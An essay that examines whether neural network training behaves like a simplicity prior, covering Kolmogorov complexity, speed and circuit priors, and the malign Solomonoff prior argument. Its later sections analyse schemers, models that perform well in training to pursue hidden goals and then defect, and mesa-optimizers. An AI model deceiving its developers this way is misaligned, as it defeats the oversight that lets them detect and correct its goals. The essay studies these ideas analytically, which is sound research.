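# Treating neural network training as a simplicity prior in alignment arguments

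## What training leaves undecided, and what a simplicity prior is

A simplicity prior is a rule for weighing explanations of the same data that gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often use such a rule to predict what training a neural network will produce. Training adjusts a network until it does well on a set of examples, but many different networks could do equally well. The simplicity idealization is the assumption that training picks roughly the network with the shortest description among those that fit the examples. Arguments about whether an AI system will answer questions honestly, or which goal it will end up with, often depend on this assumption.

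Suppose a developer trains an image classifier with red squares as the first class and blue triangles as the second, then shows it a blue square. A classifier that sorts by colour puts the blue square in the second class, and one that sorts by shape puts it in the first. Both would have perfect scores on the training images, and neither choice is a logical error. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gives a version of this example with invented objects called "thneebs". People tend to sort by shape and networks usually sort by colour, and she says nobody really knows why. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* reuses her example.

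The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. A loss function measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the correct labels, and the gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this thousands or millions of times, usually with a fresh random batch of examples at each step. With weights $w$, loss $L$ and step size $\eta$, each step replaces $w$ by $w - \eta \nabla L(w)$. Many training runs add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight drifts towards zero if it does nothing to lower the loss. Neither gradient descent nor weight decay contains a term for a program's length or running time, so if training favours short descriptions, it does so as a side effect.

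### Why colour wins

Experiments support Cotra's view, at least for simple images. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets of small geometric figures in which colour, shape, size and orientation all varied together, so any one of them was enough for a perfect score. They then tested the networks on figures that mixed the cues. Three quite different designs, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, all relied on colour, though the convolutional network did so less strongly. The ranking of cues barely changed across ten random starting points, and when the researchers left colour out, the networks relied on size instead.

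Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied networks trained on images where colour and shape predicted the label equally well. They used a simple linear decoder to try to recover each feature from the network's internal activity. The decoder recovered colour almost perfectly but shape less accurately, and in some layers it recovered shape less accurately than it had before training.

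The reason for this preference is less settled. Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to description length, which they approximated by looking for the smallest version of their convolutional network that could memorize each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference, but it covers only four cues, and parameter count within one family of networks is a rough substitute for program length.

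Other accounts of which features networks prefer don't use description length. Hermann and Lampinen found that the order of preference matched how easily their decoder could recover each feature from an untrained network, where colour was the easiest. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn whatever varies most in the raw data, which is colour in a set of coloured digits. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) derive a related mechanism for networks simple enough to analyse exactly. The error along a given feature shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is larger for features shared by large clusters of training examples, so the network learns those features first. Colour is short to describe, easy to decode from an untrained network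 and prominent in the pixels, so this example alone can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The preference can also change with training. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) studies a related preference, for shape over texture. A training regime modelled on how human vision develops raised the preference for shape from 0.34 to as much as 0.90, on a scale where 1 means always following shape.

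### Inductive bias, prior and posterior

More images in which colour and shape agree would not settle the question. The problem is general, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to count the possibilities. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. An observer learns that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and has to guess where it maps 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, so 0 maps to 0. But the remainder when $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$ is divided by 19 fits the observations equally well, and it maps 0 to 9.

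Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning process prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. It cannot come from experience alone. Expecting simple guesses to work on the next problem because they worked on past ones is itself a guess about an unseen case, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to it.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to write a bias down. A hypothesis is a candidate rule, such as "sort by colour". The prior is the weight that each hypothesis has before any data arrive. To get the posterior, multiply each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescale so that the weights sum to one. For two hypotheses this comes to

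$$\frac{P(\text{colour} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{shape} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{colour})}{P(\text{shape})} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{colour})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{shape})}.$$

Both rules predicted every training label with certainty, so the last fraction equals 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged. In the number puzzle, a learner that starts with equal weight on every function learns nothing about unseen cases from the three observations, and still gives each possible answer at 0 a probability of 1/19.

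A few blue squares in the training set would fix this problem for a classifier of coloured shapes, but alignment arguments concern cases where developers may have no such fix. Hubinger's talk treats deployment as starting once a model can take an action so harmful that feedback would come too late to correct it. Before then, a model that wants what its developers want may behave exactly like a schemer, a model that performs well in training because this serves a goal of its own that its developers did not intend. Training scores cannot distinguish the two, so predicting which one training will produce requires reasoning about inductive bias. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that alignment would be comparatively easy if it only required training away faults that show up as easily detectable behaviour. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) warns that learning can favour a simpler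 model over a more accurate but more complex one, and that many sets of training data may allow solutions that are simplistic and dangerous.

### Weighing programs by their length

Kolmogorov complexity is one way to measure which of two rules is simpler. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. The exact figure depends on the programming language.

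The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, turns this measure into a probability distribution. It gives a program $p$ of length $|p|$ bits the weight

$$2^{-|p|},$$

so each extra bit halves the weight. The formula has a concrete reading. Toss a fair coin to fill in the machine's program bit by bit, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that the tosses spell out $p$. A string can have many programs, and its total probability is the sum of their weights, which Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write as $M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|}$.

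No computer can calculate this prior. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, you would have to know whether any shorter program that is still running will ever print it, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide such questions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* recounts that practical AI research long ago set the ideal aside for this reason. The essay hypothesizes that gradient descent nonetheless finds something similar, in the form of compact algorithms built from reusable parts, but grants that the evidence does not establish a consistent bias towards simplicity.

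Enough data can outweigh a prior that favours short programs. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives each hypothesis a total in bits, which is its length plus $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to each observed label. The hypothesis with the lowest total is the most probable. If one rule is ten bits shorter than another but gives each of ten labels half the probability, the two totals are equal. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this account on coloured handwritten digits in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Colour was a simpler guide to the label than shape, but less reliable. Networks trained on few images followed colour, and networks trained on more switched to shape. In a second set-up, a watermark in the image predicted the label even better than shape but was harder to learn, and networks switched from shape to the watermark when given enough data. Across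 all settings, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976.

That is a strong result, though perhaps not quite one about Kolmogorov's measure. Marty and colleagues estimated a rule's description length from the excess loss a network accumulates while learning it, so a "simple" rule here is one that a network learns from few examples. The red squares and blue triangles are a special case in their accounting because both rules fit the labels perfectly. Given either rule, the labels take no further bits to describe, however many images there are, so the two totals differ only by the lengths of the rules.

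### Charging for time and for gates

A program's weight under the Solomonoff prior does not depend on how long it runs. A ten-bit program that runs for a million years has the same weight as a ten-bit program that finishes at once. A speed prior penalizes running time as well as length. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the idea in 2002, and Filan and colleagues study a variant that gives a program with running time $t$ the weight $2^{-|p|}/t$. The total penalty in bits is $|p| + \log_2 t$, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of code.

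Suppose programs A and B produce the same output. Program A is 10 bits long and runs for $2^{20}$ steps (a little over a million). Program B is 15 bits long and runs for $2^5$ steps (32).

| Prior | Cost of A | Cost of B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only (Solomonoff) | 10 | 15 | A, by 32 to 1 |
| Length plus log of time (Filan and colleagues) | 10 + 20 = 30 | 15 + 5 = 20 | B, by 1,024 to 1 |
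| Twice the length plus log of time (Schmidhuber) | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 + 5 = 35 | B, by about 32 to 1 |

Schmidhuber's original version counts length twice, up to a constant factor, so it favours B by much less. B's five extra bits of code save fifteen doublings of running time. If they saved only four, A would stay ahead on every row. A claim that training favours "simple and fast" models therefore means little without specifying how much extra code length a given reduction in running time is worth.

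Filan and colleagues prove that, under their prior, all the strings that no program can produce within $t$ steps have a combined probability of at most $1/t$. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, both speed priors are computable, but the methods Filan and colleagues give are impractical because they take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for their own.

Alignment writers use the name "speed prior" more loosely. Hubinger's essay *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies it to a family of penalties, some on the running time of programs and some on the size or depth of circuits. Hubinger warns that a strong enough penalty on time alone favours a lookup table, which stores the answer to every training case but has no answers for other cases. In a milder example from the same essay, balls bounce around in a box. If the balls collide only with near neighbours during training,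 the shortest program checks every pair for collisions, because one general rule is shorter than a rule with exceptions. A faster program skips the distant pairs. The two programs agree on the training data but give different results once the balls begin to mix, much as the two classifiers do on a blue square.

A circuit prior penalizes a computation by the number of gates it needs, where a gate is an elementary operation on a few bits. Circuits have no loops. A program can contain an instruction once and repeat it a million times, but a circuit that copies the program step by step needs new gates for every repetition. Copied this way, program A would need at least one gate for each of its million-odd steps, so its shorter length would give it very little advantage. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the number of gates is also a kind of description length, since a longer list of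 gates takes more bits to write down. A circuit prior therefore needs no separate simplicity term, and no weighting between simplicity and speed to tune. A penalty on a program's running time does need a simplicity term, because without one the weights do not add up to a probability distribution.

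## The separate claims inside the idealization

Predicting that training will produce the model with the shortest description means accepting five claims. Any one of them could be false while the other four are true.

1. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complex ones.
2. The complexity that matters is close to program length in a language people find natural.
3. Training returns something like a draw from the posterior, or its peak.
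4. Training goes on long enough for the rival models to fit the data equally well.
5. The bias can be computed for one part of a model, such as its goal, with everything else equal.

### From random weights to a trained model

A network's parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings give the same function, so choosing weights at random amounts to a prior over functions, in which a function's probability is the share of settings that produce it. This prior favors simple functions only if they typically have larger shares than complex ones, and experiments on small networks suggest that their shares are much larger.

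Gradient descent doesn't choose weights at random, though, so a bias among random weights may not carry over to trained ones. An argument therefore also needs a claim about which function training returns. This could be a random draw from the posterior or the function with the highest posterior probability, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose one function has a posterior probability of 10% and 900 others have 0.1% each. The first function is the most probable, but a random draw would land on one of the others nine times out of ten. Both versions of the claim fail if gradient descent tends to reach functions with a low posterior probability. This could happen if training is path dependent, meaning that the final model depends on the order in which it learned things.

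Ebtekar and colleagues treat the two questions separately. They cite a proof that, in wide networks, functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of weight space. This supports a bias toward these functions among random weights, but they leave open whether the bias extends to short programs in general and what it means for the optimizers used in practice.

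The rival rules must also fit the training data equally well, and small differences add up. A rule that gives each label 1% more probability than its rival gains about 0.014 bits per label, which makes up for a 20-bit disadvantage in length after about 1,400 labels. The result also depends on how long training runs. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of epoch-wise double descent, in which a network reaches zero training error while still doing badly on new data, then improves on new data with further training. The early and late versions both have zero training error, so a developer who stops early gets a different model. The claim of equal fit is false if training stops while one rule still has lower loss, and training can also stop before the bias has had time to take effect.

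Carlsmith also separates two reasons why training might favour simple models. First, a simple algorithm uses fewer parameters, which leaves more free for earning reward, the score that training is meant to raise. The simpler model then scores higher, so no prior is needed to choose between models with equal scores. Second, training might select for simplicity in addition to reward. Hubinger argued to Carlsmith that these are two views of the same question. Carlsmith was not convinced. He compared the problem to predicting which house someone will buy when they search very hard for the lowest price but also have other tastes that nobody understands well. Price seems a better guide to their choice than those tastes.

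### Simple in which language?

Suppose developers train a system on safe responses, and some condition E holds throughout training but not after deployment. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" as safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise, a variant of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. Every response in the training data is both safe and saferous. In English, "safe" has the shorter description. In a language where "saferous" is a basic word, "safe" has to be defined as saferous while E holds and not saferous otherwise, which is longer. A bias towards short descriptions would therefore favour safe behaviour in English and saferous behaviour in the other language.

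This works for any preference at all. Take a learner whose prior gives probability 1/2 to sorting images by shape, 1/4 to sorting by size and 1/8 to sorting by colour. Now give each rule of probability $p$ a codeword of length

$$\lceil -\log_2 p \rceil \text{ bits}.$$

Shape gets a one-bit codeword, size two bits and colour three, so this learner prefers the rule with the shortest description. A learner with the probabilities of shape and colour swapped also prefers the shortest description, in a code with those two codewords swapped. If "simple" only means "short in the code that matches the learner's own prior", then every learner favours simplicity, and knowing this doesn't help us predict which rule a learner will prefer.

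Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and contrasts it with Occam's razor, which needs a measure of simplicity chosen independently of the prior. He suspects that the Levin bound, a theoretical result often quoted in support of the idealization, has the same weakness. Under this bound, the probability that random weights produce a function $f$ is at most $2^{-K(f)+c}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ does not depend on $f$. A similar bound seems to hold for any distribution over weights, so we may learn little from it about the distribution that networks actually have. Carlsmith says he has not studied the result in depth, and notes that Chris Mingard, who has run experiments on network priors, considers it non-trivial.

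The claim about natural languages can be tested if someone chooses the language in advance. It is false if networks favour functions that are short in some network-specific code but long in Python or English.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual reply to worries about language is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each found independently in the 1960s. For any two suitable universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that for every string $x$

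$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof is short. Take the shortest program that produces $x$ on machine $V$. Then write an interpreter, which is a program for $U$ that can run $V$'s programs, and put it in front. Machine $U$ can now produce $x$ with a program that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, so $c$ need be no larger than the longer of the two interpreters. (The machines have to accept the other machine's programs unchanged. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a universal machine that fails this test because it reads its programs as tally marks, so a 20-bit program takes a million marks or more.)

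The size of the constant matters a great deal for alignment arguments. Suppose goal A takes 300 bits to describe in one language and goal B takes 320. A Solomonoff prior in that language favours A by $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one. If the constant is 200 bits, then A could take anywhere from 100 to 500 bits in a second language, and B anywhere from 120 to 520, so B could be shorter than A by up to 380 bits. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only if the gap is more than twice the constant, or 400 bits here.

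Two hundred bits is a realistic figure, and perhaps a low one. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) used lambda calculus to write the smallest interpreters he could for two minimal programming languages. The interpreter for lambda calculus itself took 210 bits, and the one for combinatory logic took 124. A universal Turing machine designed by the physicist Roger Penrose takes 5,495 bits. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp gives an 829-bit interpreter for Brainfuck, a language with only eight instructions. An interpreter for a language like Python would be far longer.

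Kolmogorov knew about this problem. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote him as expecting reasonable machines to give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference is small for the text of *War and Peace*, his example, but large for two goals whose complexities differ by 20 bits.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why the theorem is less reassuring than people think. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as strings get longer, but for a fixed string, the difference can be arbitrarily large depending on which machines are chosen. The second case usually applies to alignment arguments, because they compare particular goals or ways of answering questions. More data can't offset the difference when the rivals agree on all of it.

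A language that reverses the complexity ranking of two goals might have to be very contrived. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, show that one can always build a machine that reverses the ranking of two strings, but they hoped that natural machines would mostly agree. They compared 4,096 small Turing machines with 256 cellular automata, which are rows of cells that update by simple local rules, and ranked three-bit strings by how often each group produced them. The two rankings were similar, and matched perfectly once the researchers grouped each string with its reversal and with the string that swaps its zeros and ones.

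This is some evidence for agreement between natural languages, but three-bit strings are very different from goals. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of complexity often give similar results, though he says there could be many explanations. He does not want to assume what he calls "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is an objective property that all these measures track.

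### Network priors and Solomonoff's prior

In an experiment published in 2025, Mingard and colleagues tried to measure the prior of a real network. They chose random weights for a small fully connected network and recorded which Boolean function it computed, that is, which function from a string of bits to a single bit. The probability of a function $f$ roughly followed $2^{-\tilde{K}(f)}$, where $\tilde{K}$ is a complexity score based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens files by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. They used this score as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and noted a qualitative similarity with Solomonoff induction, which is prediction using the Solomonoff prior.

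Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting, but doubts that the link to Solomonoff is useful or even meaningful. Solomonoff's prior is guaranteed to make predictions that eventually converge on the right ones for any computable pattern. According to Sterkenburg, this is because the prior gives at least some weight to every computable hypothesis, not because it favours short programs. The same family of priors can be written without mentioning program length. No method that a computer can run has the guarantee, so a network cannot get it by resembling Solomonoff's prior.

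Calling a network an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal doesn't distinguish it from other computable methods either. For any computable method, someone could design a universal machine that emulates only that method within a chosen limit on computation. The method would then count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on that machine. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers should treat the compression result as a starting point and work out which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

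The criticism doesn't undermine the experimental result, but it weakens the step from that result to alignment arguments. Lempel–Ziv compression works by finding repeats, and a short program can produce output that has hardly any. Tromp's 2006 paper mentions the first billion digits of π, which a program of a few lines can calculate, but Lempel–Ziv compression would find very few repeats in them. So a network could favour functions with repetitive outputs without favouring short programs in general, and it isn't clear what either preference would imply about goals.

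### Measuring length from what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite Sterkenburg's paper, agree that "simplicity" on its own can stand for any preference. They propose measuring description length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning all the information a learner already has. For example, someone with no prior information needs the full text of *Hamlet* to reproduce it. Someone with the right software can use a compressed file, someone with internet access can use a one-line download command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only its name.

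Formally, the vantage point is a universal machine with access to a store of data $q$. A program that reads from $q$ needs extra bits only to specify where to look. If $q$ contains interpreters for several languages, a program can select one with a short address instead of including the whole interpreter. The 200 bits for translation then shrink to the length of the address, plus an overhead that a good choice of reference machine can keep small.

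They also prove a result about how well this kind of prior predicts. Let $L$ be a predictor's total loss in bits on a string of data $x$. Let $M^q$ be the Solomonoff prior with access to $q$, and $\mu_p$ any rival predictor with code $p$. Then

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p : x) + c,$$

where $I^q(p : x)$ is the number of bits by which access to $p$ would reduce the loss on $x$ for a learner that already has $q$. A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if its code contains information about the data that $q$ lacks, as it would if someone had copied the test answers into it. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can reliably create such information.

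This is a good answer to the question of which prior an ideal learner should use, but it doesn't establish which prior gradient descent has. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the store for an untrained network might contain common computing operations, while the store for a pretrained one might contain its training data or its weights. These choices could rank goals quite differently. A concept that appears constantly in the training data might take very few bits to refer to after pretraining but many before it. A 20-bit difference between goals could be meaningful on this approach, but only if we can specify what the network already contains.

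### Counting the parameters a network uses

In his talk, Hubinger measures the simplicity of a network's algorithm by the length of the code someone would need to rewrite it in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity" and proposes an alternative, "parameter simplicity", which is roughly the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. This measure requires no translation, so nobody has to choose a programming language, and parameters are a resource that training actually has to work with.

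Carlsmith's estimate for the concept of honesty shows how the measure works. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters has learned at least 10,000 concepts of similar complexity and uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent them. That comes to about a million parameters per concept, or one millionth of the model. He considers this estimate conservative and thinks the true number is probably lower.

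Freeing parameters for other computations that increase reward matters most when parameters are scarce. Carlsmith leaves open how to measure the number of parameters in use, which is hard when one parameter contributes to many computations. The count also depends on the network's design, so some of the language problem remains, though the design is at least a fact about the system rather than the analyst's choice.

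### Comparing goals with everything else equal

Hubinger's talk treats a model's complexity as the sum of three parts: its model of the world, its procedure for making plans and its goal. If the first two are the same in every rival, only the goal matters. Description lengths do add up in roughly this way, but with some overhead. In Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics*, the cost of joining two separate descriptions on a machine based on the LISP programming language is at most 56 bits. Tromp proves a tighter kind of bound for lambda calculus,

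$$K(x, y) \le K(x) + K(y \mid x^*) + 657,$$

where $K(y \mid x^*)$ is the length of the shortest program for $y$ that can consult $x^*$, a shortest program for $x$. The overhead cancels if it is the same for both rivals, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it is.

If $x$ is the world model and $y$ is the goal, the relevant length is the length of the goal's description for a model that already understands the world. Carlsmith makes the same point about parameters. A capable model will need a concept of honesty whatever its goal is, so aiming at honesty may take very few extra parameters.

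The comparison fails if changing the goal requires changes elsewhere. A schemer has to reason about why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith thinks this reasoning could take extra parameters that other models don't need. The comparison also fails if a network has no separate component that holds its goal. And a bias towards simple predictions may not extend to goals. Simple predictions are often right because many patterns in the world are simple, but Carlsmith notes that, unless some form of moral realism is true, a simple goal has no "true goal" to match.

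## How the ideal inductor entered alignment writing

In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964), Solomonoff asked how an ideal reasoner should predict the next symbol in a sequence, and he answered with the prior now named after him. The paper was not about neural networks or training, and he made none of the five claims in the idealization. Other researchers later applied his idea to network weights, then to ideal agents, and eventually to the question of which model training will produce.

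### Short descriptions of weights

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp brought description length into network training in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, while a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender can transmit a network's weights, followed by corrections for the network's mistakes. More precise weights mean fewer corrections but take more bits to send, so training should minimize the total number of bits. Hinton and van Camp did this by adding noise to the weights during training. If the network's predictions stay good when a weight is very noisy, a rough value is enough and the weight takes only a few bits to send.

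Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1997 paper *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* was closer to Solomonoff induction. He replaced gradient descent with a search for short, fast programs that print a network's weights. On toy problems where the right weights followed a simple pattern, such as all being equal, the search found networks that generalized from very few examples.

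Researchers deliberately built description length into both methods. The methods are evidence that networks with short descriptions can generalize well, but they aren't evidence about whether ordinary gradient descent will find them.

### Ideal agents

Solomonoff's predictor takes no actions. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that does. AIXI considers every program $q$ that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives each one its Solomonoff weight $2^{-|q|}$, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, for the same reason that none can calculate Solomonoff's prior. In 2007, Hutter and his student Shane Legg used similar weights to define a measure of intelligence for any agent $\pi$:

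$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over computable environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. An agent scores well by earning reward in many environments, and the simplest ones count the most. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI, used Solomonoff induction and AIXI as starting points for thinking about very capable systems. In a typical paper, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares pointed out that a Solomonoff predictor is outside the world it predicts, while a real AI system is part of its world, and asked what a theory would need to cover the real case. In a 2016 document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI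 researcher defended idealized theories of reasoning more generally. The researcher thought practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, but argued that any general AI would have to manage uncertainty with limited powers of deduction, and that a theory of how to do this would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people could understand.

This early work used the ideal inductor as a model of the AI system itself. A flaw in the inductor was a reason to look for a similar flaw in real designs, and the argument didn't depend on gradient descent favouring short programs.

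### The malign-prior argument

In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior would be dangerous to rely on, or "malign". Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument with examples and replies to objections. The argument concerns predictions that people will act on. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes one such case, in which people ask an inductor to predict what someone will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

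Xu starts with an invented programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to write the command that runs Python code, with each character repeated ten times, and then write the rest in Python. If the invented language had security features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would lose them. An interpreter adds only a fixed number of bits under the invariance theorem, but it can introduce behaviour nobody wanted.

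Suppose the inductor has to predict what a particular person will type. One program could simulate the person and the room, another could simulate the Earth, and a third could simulate the whole universe from its beginning. The third needs far more computation, but the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize computation, and the universe's starting conditions may be shorter to describe than the Earth's. The third program also has to specify where in the universe the typing happens, which probably takes a lot of bits. A fourth could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

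A universe with inhabitants might have a very short description. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers competing to write the shortest version have got it down to 6 bytes in one language. Xu guesses 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and allows 2 for a rule about which cell to read, for a total of about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. Xu also guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior, so the bytes describing the universe would be a tiny part of that.

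The inhabitants could discover that their physics is simple and conclude that programs which read off events in their world have substantial weight in the prior. They could then find the locations with the shortest descriptions, such as a cell that was on at the start, and take control of them. If they used these cells to broadcast accurate predictions of a data stream in our world, the program containing their world would gain weight with every correct bit. Then, just before an important decision, they could change the prediction to serve their own goals.

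This only matters if their program can compete with an honest one. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, sets out the comparison using a formula from Wei Dai. Suppose both universes have the same physical laws but different starting conditions. Each program's length is then roughly

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{start} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{location} \mid \text{laws, start}).$$

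The location is the position of the predictor's sensor in our universe for the honest program, and of one simulation in the inhabitants' universe for the other. The laws cancel, so the result depends on the other two terms.

The inhabitants may have an advantage in the last term. An honest program has to pick out one sensor from everywhere in the universe, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants would only simulate places where someone makes decisions, so picking out one of their simulations means choosing from far fewer places. They could also concentrate on people whose version of the prior happens to favour their universe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion versions do, which would give the inhabitants an advantage of 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, ignoring the rest would add another 10 bits.

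The argument requires a prior that includes every program and doesn't penalize running time. Otherwise, a program that runs long enough for life to evolve and simulate other universes would have almost no weight. Someone must also use this prior, or something close to it, to make decisions.

### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn malign without extra code for the switch, so the switch need not make it longer than a program that stays honest. The program describes only a universe, and creatures that evolve there form the plan to deceive. Arguments about schemers are similar, because a schemer's deception could also follow from its goal without being part of the goal's description.

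Solomonoff's performance guarantee is a more serious problem for the argument. The predictor's total loss exceeds any computable rival's by at most the rival's length in bits, plus a small constant. Suppose an honest program is 10,000 bits long and predicts everything with certainty. Solomonoff's predictor can then lose at most about 10,000 bits in total, however long it runs. Each time it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024, it loses 10 bits, so this can happen at most about 1,000 times. With enough data, the inhabitants lose their influence. But the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen, and a single error could do serious harm if the decision is important. No one can calculate how much data is enough, because that depends on the length of the shortest honest program.

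Wyeth also argues that only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the moments that can be briefly specified for an intervention become rarer over time. A predictor should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene, though this could take many years.

Critics have also pointed out that nothing inside a simulated universe would reveal which of its events the program outputs, so it is hard to see how the inhabitants could plan an attack. Christiano has replied that they only need to do better than the honest program, which reads the output of a camera whose builders knew nothing about the program. The inhabitants could try many channels that take few bits to specify at once. They could also decide at random whether to try, with a 1% chance of trying, which would give their program a penalty of about 7 bits.

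The blogger nostalgebraist raises a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). The inhabitants could influence the Solomonoff prior but couldn't predict how anyone would use it, because they live inside a computable program and so can't calculate the prior or simulate its users. They could only study and predict people who use computable substitutes. A practical substitute would favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the inhabitants would have little influence over the substitute.

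A reply to nostalgebraist argues that a rough understanding could be enough for manipulation. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without simulating the government or the other nine. This answers the claim that manipulation requires an exact simulation, but not the point about speed, because even a perfect understanding of a fast prior wouldn't give a slow program much weight in it.

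Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it requires a lot of the other universe. That universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because very late times may take many bits to specify. The life must also care about influencing other universes and have huge amounts of computing power to spare. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable, since the outcome depends on differences of perhaps a few dozen bits between quantities that nobody has measured.

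Some writers think Solomonoff's prior isn't essential. David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), claims that a more general argument can replace the part about induction. A long review of Xu's essay lists three sufficient conditions: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what kinds of civilization might be simulating it. On this view, the danger could also apply to speed priors and neural networks, but only once a system can do that kind of reasoning.

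### Description length as a property of training

Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each output, so it can't simulate a universe until life evolves. The idea that carries over is that a search for good predictors might find one that is pursuing a goal and predicts well only because this serves the goal.

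*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three co-authors, developed this idea for machine learning. They called a trained model a "mesa-optimizer" if it itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. A bias towards short descriptions favours such models, because a search procedure and an objective can take fewer bits to describe than a list of actions for every situation. A penalty on running time works against them, because the search takes time whenever the model runs.

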